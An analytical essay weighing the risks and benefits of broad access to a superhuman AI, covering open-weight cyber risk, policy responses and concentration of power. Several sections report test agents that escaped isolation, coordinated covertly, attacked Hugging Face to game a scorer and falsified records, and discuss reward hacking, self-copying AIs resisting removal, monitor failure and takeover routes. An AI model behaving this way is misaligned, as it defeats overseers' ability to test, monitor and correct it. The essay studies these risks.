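Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, doubts that defenders' head start in 2026 mattered much. In early autumn he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought there would have been more break-ins, but that this would have looked like existing trends speeding up. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, had been public for over a month without much visible harm.

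*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects predictions of far worse outcomes. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be an actual disaster if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic wrote that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. Mowshowitz expected chaos, with attackers having access to previously unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. Lambert replied that these predictions could be tested against events and were on course to fail.

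On 30 October, after the disclosures of Black October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive and forced change in how the industry works with software, and he was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to people who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He still thought people would muddle through. So far, he wrote, the chaos had been confined to those who run large digital products, though that could change.

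Lambert's evidence comes from a period when defenders had a head start. Glasswing's members had been searching for flaws for almost five months when GLM-5.3's weights came out, so the calm in September does not show that an April release would have been followed by calm. How much this weakens his argument depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws users had repaired by late August, and how many of them attackers would otherwise have found. Nobody has published either number. If attackers could have found 2,000 of the flaws and users had repaired 80% of those, an April release would have given attackers five times as many usable flaws. If users had repaired only 10%, the difference would have been slight, and Lambert's comparison would be fair.

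A month is also a short time to look for harm. Equifax took eleven weeks to notice its intruders, and an attacker who secretly steals information has no reason to reveal the theft.

Lambert may well be right that an open Mythos would have meant a bad year but not a collapse, and other evidence supports him. A criminal using an exploit like the one GLM-5.3 built for Firefox would still have to get victims to visit a malicious page. The hacker in Addis Ababa did considerable damage without the best available models, which suggests that many companies were already easy to break into and that a better model would have added less for an attacker like him.

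Publishing the best closed model in early 2026 would have told us little about releasing a superhuman AI. By the Lyptus figures, it would have moved attackers forward by about one doubling. Giving the public a superhuman AI straight after the models of 2026 would skip many doublings, and defenders would have had no practice against the models in between.

### Waiting for a small disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues that the public hates to prepare for a threat but reacts strongly, even excessively, once it has caused harm. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid-19, and a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. He thinks people who call for restrictions beforehand use up their influence and usually fail, so he would campaign in advance only against dangers where acting after the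 first disaster would be too late. He excludes criminal hacking because a few billion dollars in damage would lead governments to act long before the internet collapsed.

This works only if a small disaster happens before a large one becomes possible. In Alexander's example of biological attacks, going from twice as effective to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the pace Lyptus found for hacking, that is a little over four years, though biological attacks may not follow the same pace. The chance of at least one serious attempt during that time is about 99% if attempts average one a year, but only 35% if they average one every ten years.

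The government also needs time to respond. If passing and enforcing a law takes a year, the warning has to come a year earlier, and the two chances fall to about 96% and 28%. The argument is therefore strong for hacking, where attempts happen every day, but much weaker for pandemics.

Gradual progress also limits how much harm each release can do. If the model behind the first disaster only doubled the attackers' effectiveness, a ban can still stop the far more dangerous models that would have followed. If a superhuman model is released to everyone at once, the most dangerous model is already public and nobody can recall it.

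Events in 2026 fit Alexander's theory only in part. The US government acted against Fable 5 before any public disaster, so it does not always wait for one. Black October also did not end open releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out two weeks after the PHP repair, and Amazon, an American company, published Ergo's less than a month later. Alexander could answer that the damage was too small to cause the reaction he expects. If so, the threshold is quite high, and defenders should not count on a government stepping in while attacks are merely troublesome.

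### What could still be done after a release

The choices left after a bad release depend heavily on its form.

| Response | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a weakness in the safeguards | The company updates the model for everyone | Users can keep the old copy or remove the safeguards |
| Ban a user | The company closes his account | He moves to another host or runs the model himself |
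| Withdraw the model | The company switches it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 | Nobody can delete every copy |
| Cut off computing power | Reaches every user | Reaches those who rent, and misses private machines |
| Repair or disconnect the targets | Possible | Possible |

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of closed models from xAI and Google. Those companies can at least correct the models they serve.

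**Limits on computing power** would work best against the largest models, since few people own dozens of AI chips. Because five companies own most of the world's AI compute, a government could start by ordering the cloud companies under its authority to stop running the model. Hosts in other countries might keep running it. One widely used program can serve Kimi K3 on as few as eight of the newest chips, and it would be hard to find every private machine of that size. The limits would also stop defenders from using the model, unless the government made exceptions for them. And they wouldn't stop a user who had obtained a recipe for ruin before they took effect, because he would no longer need the AI.

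Legal bans can make hosting and distribution risky for companies, but enforcement has to target something other than copies already downloaded. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2026, would create an authority to order emergency shutdowns.

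Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government thinks of it, and prevent catastrophic misuse of those models, though some critics of such bills want both. Uren, by contrast, thinks the spread of open models makes keeping dangerous ones from criminals an "unwinnable battle", and wants governments to concentrate on securing the systems that criminals attack.

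**Emergency patching** works after any kind of release because it fixes the software under attack and doesn't depend on controlling the AI. Governments can set short patching deadlines for their own agencies, and AI companies can search other people's software for flaws free of charge. Z.ai offers to scan the code of open-source projects, and OpenAI began a similar scheme, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits in June 2026. If everyone got the AI at once, such schemes would begin on the same day as the attacks, and the hospital in the first table would still need its 120 days.

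Disconnecting services can cover part of that time. Police forces and government agencies took websites offline for short periods in October, but a hospital could not keep its patient records offline for 119 days. It might disconnect systems it can do without, such as its public website, and use paper in place of some others. Disconnection does nothing against a biological attack, and the nearest equivalent there is asking people to stay at home.

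Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more hopeful about shared defence, and The Next Web quotes him as saying that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. This is often true of attacks that exploit the same flaw in shared software, but less true when a superhuman AI adapts each attack to its target. Papadatos, who is also quoted in the article, calls the claim overstated. Hugging Face's own experience does show that choosing who gets early access can leave some defenders without help. When OpenAI's models broke into its systems, safeguards on the leading American models stopped it from using them to investigate, so it used GLM-5.2.

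### Safeguards before each step

Few measures work after a release, so some developers now want conditions that apply before a more capable model exists. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

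In 2015, Altman expected that if many people had AIs, they could restrain the occasional bad actor. The new proposal mainly addresses the risk of losing control of the AI itself, but it would also affect misuse. If companies had to pause at each threshold, AI abilities would grow in smaller steps, and defenders would have time to adapt to one model before the next arrived. Small disasters would also be more likely to come before large ones, as Alexander's argument requires.

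Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. A single developer outside the agreement could still publish a superhuman model, and the other companies' restraint would then have helped defenders only if they had used the extra time to prepare.

Their preferred scale for capability is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which could miss gains in hacking ability. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and additional training on tasks raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%. Perplexity might have changed very little, so a threshold based on it could have allowed the model's release despite the increase in hacking ability that led Z.ai to hold the weights back. To protect defenders, the thresholds would have to include direct tests of what a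 model can do in the fields where attacks are most dangerous.

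## When the AI does not do what its users want

Altman and Brockman proposed their limits mainly to keep people from losing control of AI. So far we have assumed that the AI is a tool that serves a hospital and an extortionist equally well. If it doesn't reliably do what either wants, having many well-meaning users offers less protection.

### Three ways to lose control

The AI might have aims of its own, whoever runs it. Developers shape an AI's aims indirectly, by rewarding some kinds of behaviour in training, and the AI may learn to pursue whatever tended to bring the reward, such as a high score. A hospital's copy and an extortionist's copy would then have the same hidden aim.

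An AI without hidden aims can still pursue a well-meaning user's goal in a harmful way. Suppose a hospital manager tells it to make sure patient records never go offline. It might copy itself onto other organisations' computers as a backup, then lock out the technicians who try to remove it, because removing it would put the records at risk.

A user can also deliberately let the AI act without supervision. In April 2023, less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an anonymous user created ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT, a free program that let GPT-4 work towards a goal step by step without a person approving each step. The user gave it goals that included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and posted about it on Twitter. It also tried to recruit another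 AI model, which refused. GPT-4 was far too weak to carry out such a plan, and nobody was harmed, but the episode is good evidence that somebody will give an AI similar goals soon after its release.

Making the AI more obedient doesn't solve this last problem, because an obedient AI would also follow an instruction to ignore all later instructions. The user doesn't have to be malicious, either. Barten and Martin point out that some owners may want their AI to take over because they think it would run the world better than people do.

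### Why more users mean more accidents

If every copy of the AI has the same hidden aim, the danger begins when the developer runs the first copy. A public release increases the danger by letting the AI run on many machines that nobody monitors. The risk that a user gives the AI a careless goal or deliberately sets it loose starts small and grows with the number of users.

If 100 million people each give the AI 100 long tasks a year, and one task in a billion leads it to do serious harm and resist correction, there will be ten such incidents a year. A developer who tested the AI on a million tasks before release would almost certainly have seen none. Even if the true rate were three in a million, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no incidents in a million tests, and public use would then lead to 30,000 a year. In a staged release, the more common failures would show up while the AI still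 had few users.

If one user in 10 million deliberately sets the AI loose, that adds another ten attempts a year, for a total of 20. Most would probably fail, since an AI with one user's budget and equipment can't do much at first. But if each had a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the annual risk would be 18%, not counting the risk from people who use the AI as an ordinary weapon.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

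The best-documented case of AIs working together against their operator's intentions is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI must turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work on a task without supervision. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but some got around both restrictions.

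*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents’ actions and reasoning.

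Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours they found a way to get the correct answers by cheating, but they assumed the automated scorer would check how they got them. METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI never added this check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

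One agent handed out work to hundreds of others, some of which passed parts of it on. Several ended their runs early to get information for the group, risking failure on their own tasks. About 7% of the records contained entries that an agent had falsified, although the investigators saw only small tests of the method. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* reports that many agents noted in their messages that the attack was outside their assigned task, and that nearly all of those took part anyway.

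Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts detected the break-in. By then the intruders had reached some internal datasets and login credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the models it distributes. The company then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours instead of days. It had to use GLM-5.2 for this because hosted models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Running GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines also kept the stolen credentials private.

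This is a success for a defender with an open-weight model, but it isn't clear that the defence ended the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. An AI that a member of the public set loose would keep running until somebody found it and switched it off.

### Bad engineering or a warning

In November 2026 an essay in Breakthrough Journal argued that there was little evidence that the agents had acted of their own volition. According to the essay, they behaved as they did because OpenAI's training had rewarded undetected cheating, and the company then gave them impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured environment, with the safeguards of its commercial products switched off. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress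 also emphasised the impossible tasks, which numbered about 200. The essay compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. Its writers, who claim no special knowledge of AI, worry more about what people will do with these tools.

Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, drew a very different lesson in three lectures in November. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AIs decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance at "something like a coin flip", though he stresses that no model or historical record supports any particular number. In 2023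 he put the chance of a takeover in which many or most people die at 10–20%, according to Al-Sibai in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*.

Christiano argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or aim to take full control. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover.

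Others who take the risk seriously are less sure it is so close. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists milder ways such an incident could end. For example, the AI might get its reward and stop seeking further control, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz adds that many people have moved their forecasts too far forward, and that the world may still look mostly normal in 2029. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible way for it to cause human extinction soon.

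Breakthrough Journal and Christiano largely agree on the cause, since both blame training that rewards cheating. Neither argument requires the AI to want anything in the human sense, because a system that raises its score by any available means can do great harm either way. They disagree about how hard the problem is to fix. OpenAI's agents also cheated on tests involving a protein database and a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the motives of AI agents, is quoted in Newsbeast as seeing this as a sign that the problem has deeper roots. Models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot have been involved in similar incidents, so one badly secured test is not the whole explanation.

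The essay's strongest point is that every prominent incident happened in testing or training, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misbehaviour by commercial models with reasonable safeguards. This is somewhat reassuring about the products on sale in 2026, but much less so about a superhuman model with open weights. Users could remove its safeguards, give it impossible tasks and run it on poorly secured machines. Some of its millions of users would do all three without meaning harm.

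### Copies that fail together

Bostrom objected to relying on many AIs because copies of one model may share a flaw. Suppose a hospital uses three copies of the released AI to check everything its main system does, and each copy misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss one harmful action in 1,000. But if half of each copy's misses come from a weakness they all share, all three miss about 5%, which is 50 times as many. Adding a hundred more copies would not bring the figure below 5%.

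Shared aims would be worse than shared blind spots, because the copies might recognise the harmful action and let it pass. More copies would then make the hospital less safe. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs about as capable as people could defeat us if they came to outnumber us and coordinated.

The July attack offers some evidence that copies of a model fail together. Most of the activity came from a single unreleased model, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. Hundreds of agents with separate tasks cheated together, and very few objected. However, OpenAI hadn't asked any of these agents to guard the others, and most of the tens of thousands it launched never used the message board. Many of those presumably could solve their tasks or never found the board.

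The investigators faced the same difficulty, because they had too many records to read and so relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed.

Hugging Face had a more independent check because GLM-5.2 comes from a different developer than the attacking models. After a release to everyone at once, defenders could still use models from other developers, but these would be weaker than the AI they were checking. Antena 3 reports Christiano's view that nobody has yet shown that this kind of supervision works. Defenders could also retrain some copies of the AI or give them different instructions. That might remove some shared weaknesses, though the copies would still share most of their training.

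### Whether obedient AIs could stop the others

Suppose most copies obey their users, but a few are out of control because their owners are careless or reckless. Barten and Martin describe two ways such an AI might take over.

On the slower route, the AI makes itself useful throughout the economy and perhaps the armed forces while hiding its aims. It gains control of factories or robots and strikes once people can no longer resist. The delay gives obedient AIs time to notice. Barten and Martin illustrate this with LogiCore-7, an imaginary logistics AI that passes its safety tests and then secretly stores copies of itself on other machines. Two separate monitoring systems raise the alarm, one because of unusual network traffic and the other because the AI is using more computing power than its work requires. The example depends on the monitors not sharing LogiCore-7's aims and on LogiCore-7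 doing something suspicious. An AI that gained its position entirely by legal means might give nobody grounds to act.

The faster route is a "blitz" by an AI that may be superhuman only in some skills, such as hacking. It might attack power and communication networks, try to have a known pathogen made, or blackmail people into working for it. An AI might try this despite poor odds because it expects its developer to replace it soon or because it overestimates itself. Barten and Martin therefore think failed attempts may come first and serve as warnings. Obedient AIs have little time to respond to a blitz, so the result depends mostly on defences already in place. Barten and Martin rate software as moderately favouring attack and biology as strongly favouring it, but they call these ratings speculative.

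Defenders could eliminate runaway copies without finding them all at once, as long as they removed them faster than they spread. Suppose 100 copies are loose on the internet and each makes one more copy of itself a day. If defenders remove 60% of all copies every day, the number shrinks by a fifth daily and about one is left after three weeks. If they remove only 40%, the number grows by a fifth daily and reaches about 4,600 after three weeks. Anything that slows removal, including legal limits on entering other people's machines, could therefore decide the outcome. An owner whose AI had escaped by accident would probably let defenders shut it down, but one who had set it loose on purpose would refuse, and defenders would have to go to the police or the courts.

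Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, commented on Barten and Martin's post that defences of this kind would work against AIs of roughly human ability but not against those that could invent truly superhuman strategies. He expects the defences to provide months or years of extra safety, which could still be crucial. He considers existing nuclear weapons the biggest risk and recommends Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) for its discussion of how to defend against it. An AI that could cause a launch through deception or hacking wouldn't need to invent a weapon. Obedient AIs could help secure the command systems beforehand, but they could do little after a launch.

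Barten and Martin conclude that the balance is uncertain and that people could face an existential threat even if developers learned to make AI obedient.

### Users who build a stronger AI

Some users would ask the released AI to design a better one. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd expects the number of AIs that can improve themselves to grow unless somebody prevents it, even if they all obey their owners. Each owner would have a reason to build a stronger AI, since a rival might do so first. The stronger AI might not be as obedient as the one that designed it, and an owner in a hurry would be tempted to skip testing it.

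Computing power would limit most users' ability to train a new model from scratch. Suppose that training takes 10^27 arithmetic operations and that each chip can usefully perform 4 × 10^14 a second. A user with eight chips would need about 10,000 years, while a company with a million chips would need about a month. If the AI found algorithms that were 1,000 times as efficient, the user would still need about ten years, and the company less than an hour.

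Users can more cheaply train the existing model a little further, connect it to better tools or let it work longer on each problem. Z.ai more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score without changing the base model. A user with a few chips could perhaps make a superhuman AI noticeably better at hacking, then use it to break into data centres and take more computing power, though they would risk detection.

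Large companies would benefit most from an AI that could do research. Christiano said in September that fully automated AI research might produce more progress in algorithms in six months than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026) reports that Christiano thought this could overcome the shortage of computing power, though the evidence was uncertain. In his November lectures, he compared AI research with mathematics, where he thought AI had achieved more in October than people had in the previous decade. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he conceded that AI research is messier and depends more on computing power.

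If Christiano is right, everyone would have equal access only until the first large company trained a successor. That company would then have to decide whether to continue before it knew how to control the result. Christiano wants developers to be able to slow down at this point, but he worries that they couldn't, because a rival might steal the model and carry on. After a public release of the weights, any government or company with enough chips could continue from the same starting point without stealing anything.

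## The case for broad access: benefits and protection against concentrated power

Supporters of broad access argue that keeping a superhuman AI from the public would also be dangerous. People would go without benefits that could save their lives, and the few who had the AI might come to rule everyone else.

### Which benefits come first

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), the company's head, Mark Zuckerberg, says he expects everybody to have a patient tutor in every subject, an assistant that looks after their health and finances, and the means to start a business without investors or a large staff. He also thinks AI will help scientists cure or prevent all diseases well before the end of the century. Meta is building the technology he describes, and much of his evidence is anecdotal, such as the videos his eight-year-old daughter can make in an evening.

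These benefits would not all arrive together. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Benefit | What it needs besides the AI | How soon people would notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a contract, a medical bill or a symptom | A phone | The same day |
| New software or a mathematical proof | Somebody, or another program, to check it | Days to weeks |
| Better education | The pupil's time and effort | Months to years |
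| Income from a new business | Customers, and often money and permits | Months to years |
| A new drug | Trials, approval and factories | Years |
| New power stations or cleaner air in buildings | Materials and builders | Years to decades |

An extortionist could do harm about as quickly as a patient could get advice. Someone making a pathogen would need months of laboratory work but could skip the trials and approvals that account for much of the time needed to develop a new drug. The worst attacks could therefore come after the quick benefits but before most of the cures.

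The quick benefits could still be worth a lot. Suppose a billion people each save an hour a week and value it at $5. They gain $260 billion a year, which would outweigh large losses from extortion. Now suppose the release also brings a 1% annual risk of an attack that kills 10 million people. If we value each life at $1 million, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, which is still less than the benefit. At a risk of 10%, the expected loss is $1 trillion a year, and the release does more harm than good.

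Some benefits also reach people who never use the AI. If it proves a theorem or repairs a program, the developer can publish the proof or the repair without releasing the model. But tutoring and advice require access, because everyone has different questions.

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. They credit electrification with part of the 23-year rise in average lifespan by the end of the century. Their example also shows that such benefits can arrive slowly, because people first had to build the power lines, pumps and refrigerators.

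### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that anyone who wants to postpone superintelligence has to count these deaths too. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who might die during an operation but faces a growing risk if it is delayed.

Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would stop ageing and raise this to 1,400. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, the launch increases life expectancy when

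(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x could be as high as 97%. If better medicine added only 20 years, x could be no higher than 33%. This is the simplest of Bostrom's models. It counts only people alive today, and he says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for rushing ahead, which he finds abhorrent.

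The usual reply to Bostrom's argument is that humanity can still benefit later but can't recover from extinction. People who die while waiting never get the benefit, though, so we have to compare the two losses. A year's delay loses at most 62 million lives, or about 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. If it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is greater than the number lost. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, on that view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

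Delay does almost as much harm when trials are slow. If a cure takes ten years to reach patients, starting a year later means it arrives in year 11, too late for a year's worth of patients. A delay does less harm if people use it to prepare, for example by building factories or speeding up drug approval.

But these figures depend on when researchers get the AI, which may be long before everyone else does. If laboratories, drug companies and hospitals had it first and the public got it a year later, most medical research would start on time. If these institutions produced 90% of the medical benefit, making the public wait a year would lead to at most 6 million deaths instead of 62 million. Those deaths would include patients with rare diseases that no institution had chosen to study. Zuckerberg thinks such patients could use AI to help find their own treatments.

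Bostrom's models do not support a release to everyone at once either. In many of them, the best course is to develop the AI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest during the pause, because researchers will have the real system to study.

### The open letter

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) supports open-weight models. NVIDIA's copy lists the first 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and Anthropic did not sign. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

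The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying a leading company's prices. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and change suppliers. They also think openness improves security, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and outside researchers can find faults in models they can examine. The signatories concede that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

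Many signatories stand to profit, since they sell the chips and cloud services that people use to run open models. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which deal with attacks every day, also signed. But the letter is about models like those of 2026. Its signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Like Alexander's plan to wait for a small disaster, this makes sense only if AI improves gradually.

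Dario Amodei replied on behalf of Anthropic that the company had never called for a ban, and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He does not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where he expects a defence to take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks China would have to take part for this to work.

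People can want broad access without wanting AI to advance as fast as possible. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a second letter, published four days after the first. In it, 1,324 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to pace automated AI development. They included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, which had signed the first letter.

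### If only a few people had it

Rulers have always depended on people to carry out their orders, and those people can resist. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can leak documents or resign. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, fears that AI could remove this check on power. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, he imagines a government targeting its opponents with AI tax inspectors that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign. He adds that the US executive has adapted to AI faster than Congress and the courts, which are supposed to restrain it.

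To prevent abuses of power, Barak would give strong AI to the bodies that oversee the government, and to journalists and ordinary citizens. They could use it to search more documents than any human watchdog could read, though they would still need the legal right to see those documents. He prefers this to relying on the AI's good character, because an AI working in a secret facility would know too little about the outside world to recognise a coup, and because he thinks it undemocratic to let AIs decide when to disobey a government.

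Zuckerberg makes a similar argument about lawyers. One person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases he deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects courts would be fairer than they are today. Alexander writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open weights could decide whether people enter the future as free yeomen or as corporate serfs, because only a downloaded AI belongs to its user. Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold its power in a decentralised way, and he much prefers the second. But he expects that OpenAI may sometimes have to give people less power to make society more resilient.

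A company could also gain a dangerous lead by improving its AI in secret. Zuckerberg suggests a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computing power. A company with 1% of the world's computing power would then have slightly more effective capacity than everyone else combined. If it released the improved AI, everyone else would get the same gain, and the company's share would fall back to 1%. This is a good reason to favour release if the improvement is in the model and not in hardware or methods the company keeps secret.

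Still, a public release would not distribute power equally. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and only governments have armies. Zuckerberg wants companies like Meta to build far more computing capacity and let the public direct most of it, but the public would then depend on Meta to keep its promise.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, criticises Zuckerberg for treating AI safety as a question of who holds power, when people may be unable to control the AI at all. Zuckerberg argues that billions of people will adopt personal AIs only if they can trust them, so developers must have solved the control problem by then. This doesn't follow, because an AI could serve people well for years and still disobey in a rare situation that none of them had met.

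David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute makes a different objection in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. Strategists spent whole careers looking for a stable nuclear balance between two main powers, and he sees little hope of finding one among 8.3 billion people. He also rejects the choice between giving everyone unrestricted AI and letting a few people monopolise it, because elected governments can regulate access. He points out that Zuckerberg treats biological threats as an exception, which suggests that Zuckerberg does not fully trust his own strategy.

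Zuckerberg also proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that engineers can secure critical systems before the public release. Barak wants safeguards and monitoring, and Altman supports releasing AI in steps. None of the three proposes giving everyone the full capability on the same day.

### Institutions under strain

In the Foundation for American Innovation's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond argued that spreading AI too quickly could destroy the freedom that supporters of broad access want. He began with a thought experiment about cheap glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothes. A doctor could spot a tumour early, but nobody would have any privacy. People could get used to this, line their walls and clothes with lead, or ask the state to inspect everyone's glasses. They could not just agree not to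 use the glasses, because each person would gain by cheating.

Hammond expects few people to misuse AI dangerously, but he thinks a few are enough to change the rules for everyone. After 19 people carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments tightened airport security and expanded surveillance. Hammond considers this an overreaction in hindsight, but most of the measures are still in place. He fears that if AI makes every shop and park feel as vulnerable as an airport, many will end up with similar controls.

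The third part of *AI and Leviathan* describes what might happen if the American government hardly adapts. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, new drugs wait for approval while people buy them on grey markets, and private companies take over policing and other public services. Hammond calls this informed speculation, but it exposes a weakness in Zuckerberg's example of the lawyers. Suppose a court can decide 10,000 cases a year and AI lawyers bring it 50,000. After one year 40,000 cases are waiting, and the court needs another four years to decide them, however good the lawyers are. The court could also use AI, but only if the law allowed it.

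The second part of *AI and Leviathan* borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty survives because the state is strong enough to protect people and society is strong enough to restrain the state. If AI strengthens private groups faster than the government, the country moves towards anarchy, and the government may try to seize control. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) develops the same idea and warns of both a despotic state and an absent one.

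Hammond values open models as a check on monopolies and does not want to stop AI, but he worries that a release to everyone at once would give courts and agencies no time to adapt.

### Watching everyone, or restricting the AI

If everyone could ask a superhuman AI how to cause a catastrophe, the police would have to stop users before they acted. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines a system for doing this in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. An AI watches the recordings and alerts an officer if the wearer seems to be preparing something terrible. The world would also need effective global governance, because a catastrophe could start in any country without such a system.

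Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people. If the AI wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, it would raise about 8,300 false alarms a day, or 3 million a year. With ten real plots a year, officers would question about 300,000 innocent people for every guilty one. Worse, a ruler could tell the system to look for political opponents, and if a world government did this, those opponents would have nowhere to flee. Bostrom recognises the danger of tyranny and does not present the tag as a plan to adopt now.

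Restricting access to the AI would avoid the need to watch everyone, but it would leave power with those who kept access. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments guard advanced AI chips and model weights somewhat as they guard the materials for nuclear weapons, to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. It relies on deterrence to stop any one country from using AI to dominate the others, since rivals could threaten to sabotage that country's AI projects. This might restrain a government that wanted to rule the world, but it would offer little protection to that government's own citizens.

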